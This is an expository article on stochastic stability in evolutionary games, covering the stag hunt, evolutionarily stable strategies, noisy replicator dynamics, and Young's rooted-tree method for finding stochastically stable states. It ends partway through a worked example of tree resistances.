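# Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Evolutionary Games

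## Why do games with several equilibria need a theory of selection?

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members meet repeatedly and whose payoffs depend on what the others do. Their behaviour changes over time, either because some ways of behaving leave more offspring or because people follow simple rules, such as copying someone who does better. These games often have several equilibria, or states at which the population could come to rest, so we need a theory of which to expect. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, proposed adding small random shocks that never stop and finding the states where the population still spends its time as the shocks shrink towards zero. These states are called stochastically stable.

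Blume (1995) remarked in *Population Games* that most interesting games have an "embarrassingly large set of equilibria", even after theorists apply all their favourite refinements (extra conditions that rule out the less plausible equilibria). A theory that allows many outcomes predicts rather little. Even a very small game can show this difficulty.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose to hunt hare or stag without knowing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses hare always catches one, worth 2. Catching a stag takes both hunters, so each gets 3 if both choose stag, and a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing. These payoffs come from Sandholm's survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, which came after Foster and Young's paper of the same title.

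| A hunter's payoff | Partner plays Hare | Partner plays Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Hare | 2 | 2 |
| Plays Stag | 0 | 3 |

In a large population of hunters who are paired at random, a share x play Stag. Hare always yields a payoff of 2, while Stag yields 3x on average, so the two strategies do equally well when x is two thirds. Hare is the better choice when x is lower, and Stag is better when x is higher.

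A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a population, this means that every strategy in use has at least as high a payoff as any other strategy would. The stag hunt has three such states. If everyone plays Hare, a hunter who switches to Stag gets 0 instead of 2. If everyone plays Stag, a hunter who switches to Hare gets 2 instead of 3. If two thirds play Stag and one third play Hare, both strategies have a payoff of 2, so nobody gains by switching. Game theorists call this last equilibrium mixed because, in the two-player game, it corresponds to each hunter choosing at random, with a two-thirds probability of playing Stag.

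The two uniform equilibria are also strict because each player has only one best reply, so a player who switches strategy alone gets a lower payoff. At the mixed equilibrium, switching alone leaves the player's payoff unchanged, which, as shown later, makes this equilibrium fragile.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between the strict equilibria, and in this game the criteria select different ones. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. All Stag is payoff dominant here, since each player gets 3 rather than 2. Risk dominance concerns a player who has no idea what the partner will do and so treats the two choices as equally likely. For this player, Stag yields 1.5 on average and Hare yields 2, so all Hare is risk dominant. A lone deviator also loses more at all Hare (2) than at all Stag (1). In a symmetric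 game with two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the one where that loss is larger.

The conflict depends on the size of the prizes. Sandholm (2007) notes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that Hare is risk dominant as long as a shared stag is worth less than twice a hare. If the value of the shared stag rises from 3 to 5, Stag meets both criteria.

One can argue for either equilibrium at 2 and 3. Hunters who could talk beforehand would presumably all prefer to meet at Stag, but Hare is safe, and a hunter who chooses it need not trust anyone. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and made risk dominance the criterion. Both positions rest on what a thoughtful player would choose in a single encounter, whereas members of a population with a history of play can look at what others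 are already doing.

### Adaptation without mistakes

The population view goes back to the beginnings of the subject. Blume quotes a passage from John Nash's doctoral dissertation in which Nash drops the assumption that players know the whole game or can reason their way through it. He supposed instead that they learn from experience how well each strategy does against opponents drawn at random from large populations. Nash did not work out how behaviour would then change from day to day. Later theorists proposed rules for this, and two of them are enough here.

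Under the best-reply rule, hunters reconsider their choice one at a time, at random moments, and pick the strategy with the higher payoff given the current shares of Stag and Hare. If 65 of 100 hunters play Stag, its payoff is slightly below Hare's payoff of 2, so the next hunter to reconsider picks Hare. Each switch to Hare lowers the payoff to Stag further, which gives later hunters even more reason to pick Hare, until no Stag hunters remain. If 68 hunters play Stag at the start, its payoff is slightly above 2, and hunters switch to Stag until all 100 play it.

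The replicator dynamic is gentler. It makes the growth rate of each strategy's share equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. In the stag hunt this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

The last factor is the payoff gap between Stag and Hare, which changes sign at two thirds. When 60 per cent play Stag, Stag pays 1.8 against an average of 1.88, so the Stag share shrinks at a rate of 8 per cent per unit of time. Biologists read the equation as natural selection, with payoffs as reproductive success. Sandholm explains how it can also describe imitation. A person picks someone else at random, compares payoffs, and if the other is doing better, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. A strategy nobody uses therefore stays unused, since there is nobody to copy. Under best reply, people can adopt an unused strategy, but the size of the payoff gap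 doesn't matter, so a hunter switches as readily for a gain of a hundredth as for a large one.

Despite these differences, both rules divide the starting points at the same place. The population goes to all Hare if the share playing Stag starts below two thirds, and to all Stag if it starts above. The set of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Hare's basin covers two thirds of the line and Stag's covers the rest. The mixed equilibrium is the border between them, and after any small change in the share, the population keeps moving away from it.

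So two populations that play the same game by the same rule, but start with a difference of three hunters in a hundred, end up with opposite habits and keep them. The payoffs alone do not determine the outcome. Predicting it also requires knowing where the population began, and for an old convention that information is usually lost.

Waiting does not help either. Blume proves that under error-free best reply a population never leaves a strict equilibrium, because everyone has a single best reply and is already playing it. In larger games the starting point can even determine whether the population settles. In Blume's example, two groups of players have three strategies each, and the only strict equilibrium is the one in which both groups use their third strategy. If nobody uses a third strategy at the start, the population cycles through the remaining combinations. At each combination one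 group gains by switching, and the other group then gains by responding. Nobody switches to a third strategy, because it yields nothing against the current opponents.

### One invasion, or a steady stream of them

Biologists had a test for the stability of an equilibrium before economists took up the question. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, wanted to explain why animals so often settle disputes by display when they could injure each other. His tool was the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write E(I, J) for the payoff of strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

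- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that J does worse against the established strategy than the established strategy does against itself; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well against the established strategy, but loses ground when its users meet each other.

In a population where everyone plays an ESS, a rare mutant strategy does not spread. Hare is an ESS because a Stag mutant gets 0 where the hare hunters get 2. Stag is also an ESS because a Hare mutant gets 2 where the stag hunters get 3. The mixed strategy is not an ESS. Every strategy gets 2 against it, so the second condition applies, and Stag earns 3 against Stag while the mixed strategy earns only about 2.67. A few Stag mutants would therefore spread, and so would a few Hare mutants.

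The ESS condition thus rules out the equilibrium that nobody expected to last, but it does not select among the others. Maynard Smith wrote that a game may have more than one ESS, and that the population's initial composition determines which one it reaches.

In an equivalent form of the definition that Sandholm gives, the established strategy must earn more than the mutants whenever the mutants' share of the population is small enough. The definition leaves out the size of this threshold and requires only that there be one, however low. Both equilibria therefore count as ESSs, although hare hunters earn more than stag mutants as long as the mutants make up less than two thirds of the population, while stag hunters earn more than hare mutants only if the mutants make up less than one third.

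The definition of an ESS also assumes that one small group of mutants arrives and that the population has as long as it needs to drive them out before anything else happens. The definition is convenient because one can check it from the payoff table alone, without a model of how behaviour changes. But mutations recur, as do human slips, experiments and misunderstandings, so a second group may arrive before the first has gone. Foster and Young therefore objected that the ESS does not capture long-run stability in a system under random shocks. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, likewise set out to study "ongoing mutations, not a one-shot mutation".

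Small random shocks have little effect on a large population over a limited period, but they can matter when they recur indefinitely. Sandholm presents a theorem showing that, for any fixed length of time and margin of error, the random path of a large enough population will almost certainly stay within that margin of the smooth path that a deterministic equation predicts. The theorem does not extend to an unlimited horizon. If every strategy always has some chance of being someone's next choice, the population will visit every possible state infinitely often.

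A small example shows how long a switch between equilibria can take. Ten hunters all play Hare, but in each period each hunter independently has a 0.1 probability of playing Stag by mistake. Eight or more will make this mistake together about once in 2.7 million periods. Eight in ten is well above the two thirds needed to make Stag the better reply, so the hunters will stay with Stag if they then respond to what they see. Over an infinite horizon, this switch is certain to happen, and so is a switch back to Hare.

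These mistakes differ in kind from those in the older literature on refinements, where a theorist checks whether an equilibrium would survive if players allowed for the chance that others might make mistakes. Blume describes those mistakes, called trembles, as existing only in the players' heads. In an evolutionary model, players actually make mistakes, which move the population from one state to another.

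### Shares of time

If a population can leave every equilibrium, it never settles at one permanently, so we need to find out how much of its time it spends at each. We can do this with the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the present state, not on how the process got there. A hundred hunters with the habits just described form a Markov chain whose state is the number of Stag hunters, from 0 to 100, because that number alone determines the probabilities of the next change.

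Suppose a chain has two states, A and B, and that in each period it leaves A with probability 0.01 when in A and leaves B with probability 0.001 when in B. A stay in A then lasts 100 periods on average, and a stay in B lasts 1,000. A round trip takes 1,100 periods on average, 100 of them in A. In the long run, the chain therefore spends 1/11 of its time in A and 10/11 in B.

These two shares make up the stationary distribution of the chain. One can also find them by balancing the traffic between the states, since over a long stretch the process must move from A to B as often as it moves from B to A:

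(share in A) × 0.01 = (share in B) × 0.001.

Because the shares add up to one, this determines both. The name comes from the fact that if the probabilities of being in A and B are 1/11 and 10/11 today, they will still be 1/11 and 10/11 tomorrow.

The effect of the starting point disappears over time. A process that begins in A has a 39 per cent chance of being in A after 100 periods, and one that begins in B has a 6 per cent chance. After 500 periods the figures are 9.5 and 9.1 per cent, and both approach 1/11. More generally, any chain with finitely many states that can get from every state to every other has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state from any start. Error-free adaptation in the stag hunt lacks this property because the process cannot leave all Hare or all Stag.

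The shares depend only on the ratio of the two exit probabilities. If both are a thousand times smaller, so that the process leaves A with probability 0.00001 and B with probability 0.000001, the shares are still 1/11 and 10/11. The stays become a thousand times longer, and the influence of the starting point takes a thousand times longer to fade. The shares remain the same however small the probabilities become, as long as they are positive and their ratio is unchanged. If both are exactly zero, the process stays wherever it began. Even very rare errors can therefore give a population a definite long-run pattern that does not depend on its history.

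The stag hunt with a hundred hunters has 101 states instead of two, but its two uniform equilibria can be compared in the same way. Blume ignores the process except when it is in the all-Hare or all-Stag state, which leaves a two-state chain. The long-run share of all Stag, divided by that of all Hare, equals the ratio of two probabilities, both of which may be very small. The first is the probability that a population leaving all Hare reaches all Stag before it returns, and the second is the probability of the opposite passage.

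## What did Foster and Young propose in 1990?

In the example with ten hunters, the population left an equilibrium because many individuals made mistakes at once. Foster and Young's model, published in a journal of theoretical population biology in October 1990, is coarser. It starts from the replicator dynamic and adds random shocks that continuously and directly change the share of the population using each strategy.

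### The replicator dynamic with shocks

For a game with n strategies, the model has one equation for each strategy i:

dxᵢ = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] dt + σ xᵢ Γᵢ(x) dW.

The first term is the replicator dynamic and the second is the noise. The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and x is the list of all the shares.
- A is the payoff table, (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against a random opponent, and x·Ax is the average payoff in the whole population.
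- dt is a very short stretch of time, and dxᵢ is the change in the share during it.
- W is a list of n independent Wiener processes, the standard model of continuous random motion. Over a time span h, each one moves by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance h, whatever it did before. dW is the movement during dt.
- Γᵢ(x) is a list of n weights that determine how strongly each random movement acts on the growth of strategy i.
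- σ is the noise level.

Avrachenkov and Borkar (2018), in *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, write the equation in this form and require that the weights change continuously with the shares and that the sum of xᵢΓᵢ(x) over all strategies be zero. The second condition makes the random gains of some strategies equal the random losses of the others, so the shares always add up to one.

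Foster and Young attributed the noise to mutation and migration. Migration also gave them a reason to reflect the process at its boundary. When a strategy's share reaches the edge of the allowed region, newcomers push it back inside, so no strategy disappears permanently.

The drift due to the replicator dynamic grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of random shocks grows only in proportion to the square root of time. When 60 per cent of the hunters play Stag, the replicator dynamic lowers that share by 0.048 per unit of time. If shocks move the share with a standard deviation of 0.1 over the same unit, then over a hundredth of a unit the drift is about 0.0005 and a typical shock is 0.01, about twenty times as large. If the drift stayed constant, it would equal the typical shock after about four units. The path therefore looks like pure noise over short intervals but mostly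 follows the replicator dynamic over longer ones.

### The stochastically stable set

For each positive σ, the process has a stationary distribution. Because the shares vary continuously, the long-run fraction of time at any exact state is zero, so the definition of the stochastically stable set uses neighbourhoods of states. A state belongs to the set if, for every neighbourhood of it, the fraction of time spent there stays above some positive number as σ shrinks. Blume similarly writes of the 1990 idea that the fraction of time must stay "bounded away from zero". If the stationary distributions converge, the fraction of time the process spends within any given distance of the stable set tends to one.

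The order of the two limits matters. Foster and Young first let time go to infinity at a fixed noise level, and then let the noise go to zero. If the order were reversed, the noise would vanish first, and the population would settle in whichever basin of attraction it started in.

Later papers mostly use finite Markov chains, which makes the definition simpler. Blume calls a state stochastically stable if its stationary probability has a positive limit as the noise vanishes. This is the older definition applied to a finite set of states, where each state is a neighbourhood of itself. Blume also points out that stability is a property of whole recurrent classes, the smallest sets of states that the unperturbed process cannot leave. If a class is a cycle and one state in it is stochastically stable, so are the others.

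The simpler definition works only if the limit exists. Blume infers that it does from the continuity of the choice probabilities, but continuity is not quite enough to guarantee it. Suppose that a population leaves state A with probability ε and state B with probability ε(2 + sin(1/ε)). Both probabilities shrink continuously to zero, yet the share of time in A keeps oscillating between a half and three quarters. The standard models avoid this because their mistake probabilities shrink in a regular way, for instance in proportion to a power of ε.

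### Depth decides

Foster and Young announced that one can compute the stable set analytically with potential theory. The method is easiest to follow when a single number x describes the population and the shocks are equally strong at every x:

dx = −U′(x) dt + σ dW.

The potential U is like the height of a landscape. The population drifts downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and the stable rest points are at the bottoms of the valleys, or wells.

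Let p(x) be the stationary density, which measures how much time the process spends around x. Drift carries probability past the point x at a rate of −U′(x)p(x). Noise spreads it from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate of −(σ²/2)p′(x). If both ends reflect the process, nothing can leave, so in the long run these two flows must cancel at every point:

U′(x)p(x) + (σ²/2)p′(x) = 0.

The solution is a density proportional to exp(−2U(x)/σ²). The process spends more time where U is lower, and dividing by σ² magnifies every difference in U as the noise weakens. If one well is deeper than another by 0.02, the density at its bottom is exp(0.04/σ²) times the density at the bottom of the other.

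The stag hunt fits the same scheme, if one takes shocks of constant strength as a simplification. Its drift is x(1 − x)(3x − 2), where x is the share playing Stag, so

U(x) = x² − (5/3)x³ + (3/4)x⁴.

The height is 0 at all Hare, 8/81 (about 0.099) at the border between the basins, and 1/12 (about 0.083) at all Stag. All Stag is therefore only about 0.015 below the border.

| σ² | Density ratio for a depth difference of 0.02 | Density ratio of all Hare to all Stag |
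|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁷² |

All Hare is therefore the only stochastically stable state. The share of time a population spends in each well also depends on the well's width, because the population can wander further in a wide well. Hare's well is narrower, which reduces its advantage by a factor of about 0.7 when the noise is weak. This factor stays the same as σ shrinks, so it cannot offset Hare's advantage in depth, which grows exponentially.

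Differences in the strength of the shocks from state to state can offset Hare's greater depth. Suppose shocks are three times as strong wherever Hare is the better reply. Tripling the noise reduces the effect of a slope to a ninth, so Hare's effective depth falls from 0.099 to 0.011, below Stag's 0.015. Stag is then stochastically stable, although the payoffs and the basins are unchanged. In Foster and Young's equation, the weights Γ represent how the strength of the shocks varies across states, so the prediction depends on them as well as on the game.

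### When there is no landscape

With three or more strategies, the drift often has no height function. In rock–paper–scissors, the population tends to cycle from mostly Rock to mostly Paper to mostly Scissors and back to Rock. A height function would have to fall throughout the cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a substitute, the quasi-potential, which measures how much the noise must push against the drift to move the population to a given state.

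Write b(x) for the drift at x, and let φ(t) be a path that the population might take. If the shocks are equally strong in every direction, the cost of the path is

S(φ) = ½ ∫ |dφ/dt − b(φ)|² dt.

The action S(φ) of a path φ adds up the squared difference between the path's velocity and the drift, so it is zero for a path that follows the drift and positive for any path that needs help from the shocks. When σ is small, the probability that the process stays close to the path is roughly exp(−S(φ)/σ²). The process is therefore far less likely to follow a path with action 0.2 than one with action 0.1, and if several paths lead to the same place, nearly all crossings follow the one with the lowest action. The quasi-potential from one state to another is the lowest action of any path between them, over any length of time. Where the strength of the shocks varies, the formula divides the squared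 difference at each point by the strength of the noise there, so moving against the drift adds less to the action where the noise is strong.

In one dimension this gives the same answer as the landscape. The most likely way out of a well is to retrace the downhill path in reverse at the same speed. The action of this path, a measure of the noise it requires, is twice the height climbed. It is 16/81, or about 0.198, from all Hare to the border, and about 0.031 from all Stag. The difference is 1/6, the number in the density ratio exp(1/(6σ²)).

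When a population has more than two rest points, the path of least resistance from one to another may pass through a third. The resistances between all pairs must then be combined into a single number for each rest point, using the tree method described in the next section. The stochastically stable states are those with the lowest number.

### Neither an ESS nor an attractor

Foster and Young distinguished stochastic stability from both the ESS and the attractor, a set of states to which the noise-free process returns after any small disturbance. Imhof (2005) reports in *The Long-Run Behavior of the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* that they found the ESS was not "quite the right concept of dynamical stability" for biology because of its local character. Stochastic stability is nonetheless commonly described as a refinement of evolutionary stability.

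The word "refinement" does fit the stag hunt. All Hare and all Stag are both ESSs and attractors, and the small-noise limit selects only all Hare. Avrachenkov and Borkar call an attractor that is not selected metastable and compare it to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. A population at all Stag may remain there for a long time, even though its long-run share of time there tends to zero as the noise weakens.

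However, a refinement should only select from the original list, and some games have no ESS. One example is rock–paper–scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. No pure strategy is an ESS, because another pure strategy beats it. The only Nash equilibrium is the equal mixture, and it fails the second ESS condition because Rock earns 0 against Rock, while the mixture earns −1/3 against it. Under the replicator dynamic, the population spirals away from the mixture towards the edges. It passes close to all Rock, all Paper and all Scissors in turn, and spends longer near each one with every round.

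Weak shocks that treat the three strategies alike, with reflection at the edges, end each stay near a uniform state after a finite time. As the shocks weaken, the stays grow longer but the moves between them don't, so the share of time spent near the three uniform states tends to one. These states form the stochastically stable set, though none of them is a Nash equilibrium and so none is an ESS. Nor is any of them an attractor by itself, since a few players using the strategy that beats it can take over. The stochastically stable set is never empty, because the population has to spend its time somewhere, so even games with no ESS have at least one stochastically stable state.

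### The correction of 1997

The possible combinations of shares for three strategies form a triangle, and with more strategies they form a higher-dimensional figure with edges and corners. The uniform equilibria, which are the most important to compare, lie at the corners. Freidlin and Wentzell's standard results do not cover such a space, a difficulty that Avrachenkov and Borkar trace to the edges and corners. In a two-page correction in 1997, Foster and Young therefore used an extension by Robert Anderson and Steven Orey, which handles processes that reflect at a boundary. The correction changed how the small-noise limit is computed but kept the idea of a stochastically stable set.

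A reflecting boundary pushes the population at no cost to the noise, so it can alter which paths are cheap. It can even determine which equilibrium is stable. Suppose that the shocks in the stag hunt have strength σx(1 − x), so that they fade out as the population becomes uniform. The density then contains the factor

x^(−4/σ²) (1 − x)^(−2/σ²),

which grows so fast at both ends that the total is infinite. Without walls, no stationary distribution exists. With walls at 1 and 99 per cent Stag, one does exist, and for weak noise nearly all of it lies at the Hare end. The exponent is twice as large there because a lone deviator loses 2 at all Hare and only 1 at all Stag.

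But if migration keeps at least 1 per cent of the population playing Stag and guarantees only 0.001 per cent playing Hare, the wall at the Stag end lies much closer to the corner, and the density can rise further before reaching it. The logarithm of the density, multiplied by σ²/2, approaches 11.5 at that wall and 9.2 at the Hare wall, so the population spends all but a vanishing fraction of its time near the Stag end. The theory must therefore specify how rare strategies return, which a general appeal to small shocks does not do.

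Avrachenkov and Borkar remove the boundary with a change of variables. They write each share as the square of a new variable. The squares add up to one, so the population becomes a point on a sphere, which has no boundary. They also move the source of the noise to individual encounters between members of the population. For potential games, in which a single function rises along every noise-free path, their process is a noisy climb of that function on the sphere, and Freidlin and Wentzell's results apply directly.

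### Shocks to payoffs

Fudenberg and Harris (1992), in *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, let the shocks hit payoffs. Write Zᵢ for the number of individuals who play strategy i. Then

dZᵢ = Zᵢ [(AX)ᵢ dt + σᵢ dWᵢ],

where X is the list of shares and σᵢ is the noise level of strategy i. One can think of weather that helps or harms everyone with the same way of life. Such a shock multiplies the number of existing users, so a strategy without users stays without them, and one with some users never quite loses them all in finite time. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2007), in *Robust Permanence and Impermanence for the Stochastic Replicator Dynamic*, regard this as the biologically more natural model.

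However, it lacks the independence from the starting point that equilibrium selection needs. In the stag hunt with equal noise levels, the logarithm of the ratio of Stag to Hare hunters drifts at the rate 3x − 2, the ordinary payoff difference, and receives shocks of constant strength. If 60 per cent play Stag at the start, the probability that the population ends up at all Stag is therefore about 21 per cent when σ² = 0.1 and less than 1 per cent when σ² = 0.01. Noise can carry the population across the border early on, but the shocks to the shares fade near a uniform state, and the population eventually settles on one strategy. Imhof proved that in any game where every pure strategy is a strict equilibrium, the process converges to one of these equilibria with probability one if the noise is weak enough.

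Fudenberg and Harris restored a unique long-run distribution by adding mutation, a steady flow of individuals into every strategy. They identified a class of games in which this distribution concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes. In *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2000), Cabrales extended the approach to games with many strategies. He modeled the two sources of randomness separately, whereas Foster and Young had used a single kind of shock.

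Without mutation, the model is more informative about games in which strategies can coexist. Imhof showed that if an ESS includes every strategy and the noise is weak, the process has a unique stationary distribution concentrated near the ESS, and gave an explicit bound on that concentration. Suppose each of two strategies earns 1 against the other and 0 against itself, so that the ESS is an equal split. With σ² = 0.01, Imhof's bound guarantees that each share is between 40 and 60 per cent at least 87.5 per cent of the time. In *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Imhof (2009) derived the exact distribution for a class of games that includes this one, and the exact figure is above 99 per cent. Their formula also covers strong noise, under which nearly all of the population plays the same strategy most of the time, although each strategy's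 average share is still one half.

Strategies can coexist without an ESS. Benaïm and colleagues considered games in which no strategy dies out under the noise-free dynamic, though the shares may cycle forever. An example is the hypercycle, a model of early chemical evolution in which each type of molecule helps the next one in a ring to multiply. With five or more types, the shares no longer settle at the central rest point. Under a general condition that the hypercycle meets, the strategies still coexist if the noise is weak enough, and the population spends nearly all of its time close to the states that would attract it without noise.

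### Volatility as a cost

Payoff shocks also change which strategies do well, because growth compounds. A group that grows by 10 per cent in one period and shrinks by 10 per cent in the next ends up 1 per cent smaller, although its average growth rate is zero. Hofbauer and Imhof therefore subtract half the noise variance, σᵢ²/2, from every payoff of strategy i. Many results about the noise-free dynamic then carry over to this modified game. For example, if the process keeps returning to every region and has a stationary distribution on the interior, the shares averaged over time converge to the modified game's only Nash equilibrium in which every strategy is used.

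They also proved that a strict equilibrium of the modified game is stable, meaning that a population that starts close enough to it will very probably stay nearby and converge to it. The condition for all Stag is that the noise variance of Stag exceeds that of Hare by less than 2, whereas Imhof's earlier condition required the variance of Stag itself to be below 1. If both strategies have a variance of 1.5, only the later theorem shows that all Stag is stable. When the variances are equal, the correction cancels out, so every strict equilibrium of the original game is stable at any noise level.

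When the variances are unequal, noise can reverse the prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Defection therefore takes over under the ordinary replicator dynamic. Imhof proved that defection dies out if its noise variance exceeds that of cooperation by more than twice the largest gain from defecting. For example, mutual cooperation might give each player 3, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 5 while the partner gets 0. The largest gain is then 2, so defection's variance must exceed cooperation's by more than 4. Imhof suggests that the model may explain the spread of cooperation, but it would do so only where defectors face far more volatile returns than cooperators. In the small-noise limit, where all the variances shrink towards zero, the condition fails and defection takes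 over again.

The size of the correction also depends on how the noise is modelled. The equation above follows the Itô convention, under which each shock is independent of the current state. Hofbauer and Imhof show that under the Stratonovich convention, which suits noise that approximates rapid but smooth fluctuations, the extra growth term cancels the deduction exactly. Every strict equilibrium of the original payoff table is then stable, even if the variances differ.

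### From shocks to mistakes

Foster and Young, like Fudenberg and Harris, applied noise to the population as a whole. Blume contrasts this with papers that add noise to individual decisions: Canning (1992); Blume (1993); Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993); and Young (1993). In these models, people usually choose a best reply to what they observe or expect, but sometimes choose something else.

The change affects how noise depends on population size. A harsh winter can hit a million hunters as hard as it hits a hundred, but independent mistakes average out in a large population. If each hunter errs with probability 0.1, the share who err has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points among 100 hunters and 0.3 points among 10,000. Large populations therefore switch between equilibria much less often when the noise comes from independent mistakes.

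In the models of individual mistakes, someone can choose an unused strategy by mistake, so no strategy is lost for good and the process needs no reflecting wall. The continuous equation relied on migration or mutation for this. If all mistakes are equally likely, the number of people who must err measures how hard a switch is. In a population of 100 stag hunters, it takes 67 mistakes to make Stag the better reply when everyone plays Hare, and 34 to make Hare the better reply when everyone plays Stag.

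## How are stochastically stable states computed?

When a game has only two strict equilibria, as the stag hunt does, and all mistakes are equally likely, it is enough to compare how many mistakes it takes to leave each one. With three or more equilibria, the comparison is harder because a population can leave each equilibrium in several directions, and the easiest route between two of them may lead through a third. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) proved a theorem that covers any finite number of equilibria. Betz and Le Roux (2015) note in *Stable states of Perturbed Markov Chains* that Young presented it as a finite version of results by Freidlin and Wentzell, whose quasi-potential serves the same purpose for continuous shocks.

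### Regular perturbations

The theorem concerns a family of Markov chains on the same finite set of states, with one chain for each noise level ε. At ε = 0 the chain is the unperturbed process. Let P(x, y) be the probability of moving from state x to state y in one period, which depends on ε. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, calls the family a regular perturbation if it meets three conditions:

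- For every positive ε, the process can get from any state to any other, and it does not return to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of periods.
- As ε tends to zero, every P(x, y) tends to its value in the unperturbed process.
- If a move is possible when ε is positive, its probability shrinks like a fixed power of ε. In other words, there is a number r(x, y), zero or larger, such that P(x, y) divided by ε^r(x, y) tends to a positive, finite limit.

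The exponent r(x, y) is the resistance of the move. It is zero for any move that the unperturbed process can make. If hunters err independently with probability ε, a move that needs three errors has a probability close to a constant times ε³, so its resistance is 3. The constant depends partly on how many different trios of hunters could make the errors. It does not affect which states are stable when one resistance total is strictly lowest, because a difference in powers outweighs any constant when ε is small enough. For example, 1,000ε³ is smaller than ε² once ε is below 0.001.

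Without the condition on powers, there may be no stable state. Betz and Le Roux give an example with two states, in which the process leaves x with probability ε² and y with probability ε^(2 + cos(1/ε)). As ε falls, the second exponent keeps swinging between 1 and 3, so the share of time in x swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Neither state's share stays above a fixed positive number.

Weaker conditions are enough for many purposes. *Stochastic Stability in Schelling's Segregation Model with Markovian Asynchronous Update* (2018) requires only that the probability of a move that needs noise stay between two constant multiples of a power of ε, and counts a state as stable if its share of time stays above some positive number. By that definition, both states are stable in the earlier example where the share of time in A oscillated between a half and three quarters. Betz and Le Roux drop powers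 of ε altogether and prove that stable states exist whenever, for any two products of transition probabilities, one stays below a constant multiple of the other as the noise vanishes.

### Recurrent classes and the resistances between them

The first step is to set ε to zero and find the recurrent classes, since the unperturbed process ends up in one of them from any starting point.

Young's 1996 paper gives an example about property in marriage. Men and women each propose that the wife own everything, that the husband own everything, or that they own it jointly. If a couple's proposals match, a sole owner gets 5 and the other spouse 1, while joint owners get 3 each. If the proposals differ, both get nothing. In each period, people either repeat their last proposal or choose a best reply to what the other group proposed in the period before. Occasionally someone proposes an arrangement at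 random.

Without random proposals, the only recurrent classes are the three norms in which everybody proposes the same arrangement. Once everyone agrees, nobody gains by changing. From any other state, there is some chance that all the men choose one best reply and all the women choose one, possibly different from the men's. If the two differ, there is some chance that the women all repeat their proposal while the men all switch to match it.

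The next step is to find the resistance from each class to each other class, which is the lowest total along any path between them. Suppose the norm is that wives own everything, which gives wives 5 and husbands 1. If a share p of the women propose joint ownership by mistake, a man expects 3p from proposing it too and 1 − p from sticking to the norm. Joint ownership becomes a best reply for men when p reaches a quarter, and once the men have switched, the remaining women follow without further mistakes. The men could also start the change, but five eighths of them would have to err before joint ownership became a best reply for women. The resistance from this norm to joint ownership is therefore a quarter of a group.

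By the same calculation, it takes mistakes by a sixth of a group to move from one kind of sole ownership to the other, and by three eighths to leave joint ownership. In groups of 24, the three resistances are 6, 4 and 9 mistakes.

In models with many states, finding the most probable path is a shortest-path problem. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, solves it with Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm, using minus the logarithm of each move's probability as its length. This also works when mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, in which case counting mistakes is not enough.

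### Rooted trees

The next step is to combine the resistances into one number for each class. A tree rooted at a given class has exactly one arrow from each other class to another class, and following the arrows leads from every class to the root. The tree's resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. Young calls the lowest resistance of any tree with a given root the stochastic potential of that root.

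The theorem states that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in the recurrent classes with the lowest stochastic potential.

In the marriage example with groups of 24, one of the lowest-cost trees for joint ownership has an arrow from wives' ownership to husbands' ownership (cost 4) and an arrow from husbands' ownership to joint ownership (cost 6), for a total of 10. The lowest-cost tree for either kind of sole ownership costs 13, because it needs an arrow out of joint ownership (cost 9) and an arrow out of the other kind of sole ownership (cost at least 4). Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable. Young notes that it would remain so if sharing were less profitable, as long as sharing gave each spouse more than √5, or about 2.24.

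An example with less symmetry shows why whole trees are needed. Suppose there are three recurrent classes, A, B and C, with these direct resistances:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | – | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | – |

Comparing the classes two at a time leads in a circle. It is harder to go from B to A than from A to B, which favours B over A. Likewise, the resistances between B and C favour C, but those between A and C favour A. The trees give a definite answer. Each root has three of them:

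| Root | Both arrows point to the root | A chain through one class | A chain through the other class | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B→A, C→A: 3 + 4 = 7 | C→B→A: 3 + 3 = 6 | B→C→A: 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| B | A→B, C→B: 2 + 3 = 5 | C→A→B: 4 + 2 = 6 | A→C→B: 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 |
| C | A→C, B→C: 5 + 2 = 7 | A→B→C: 2 + 2 = 4 | B→A→C: 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 |

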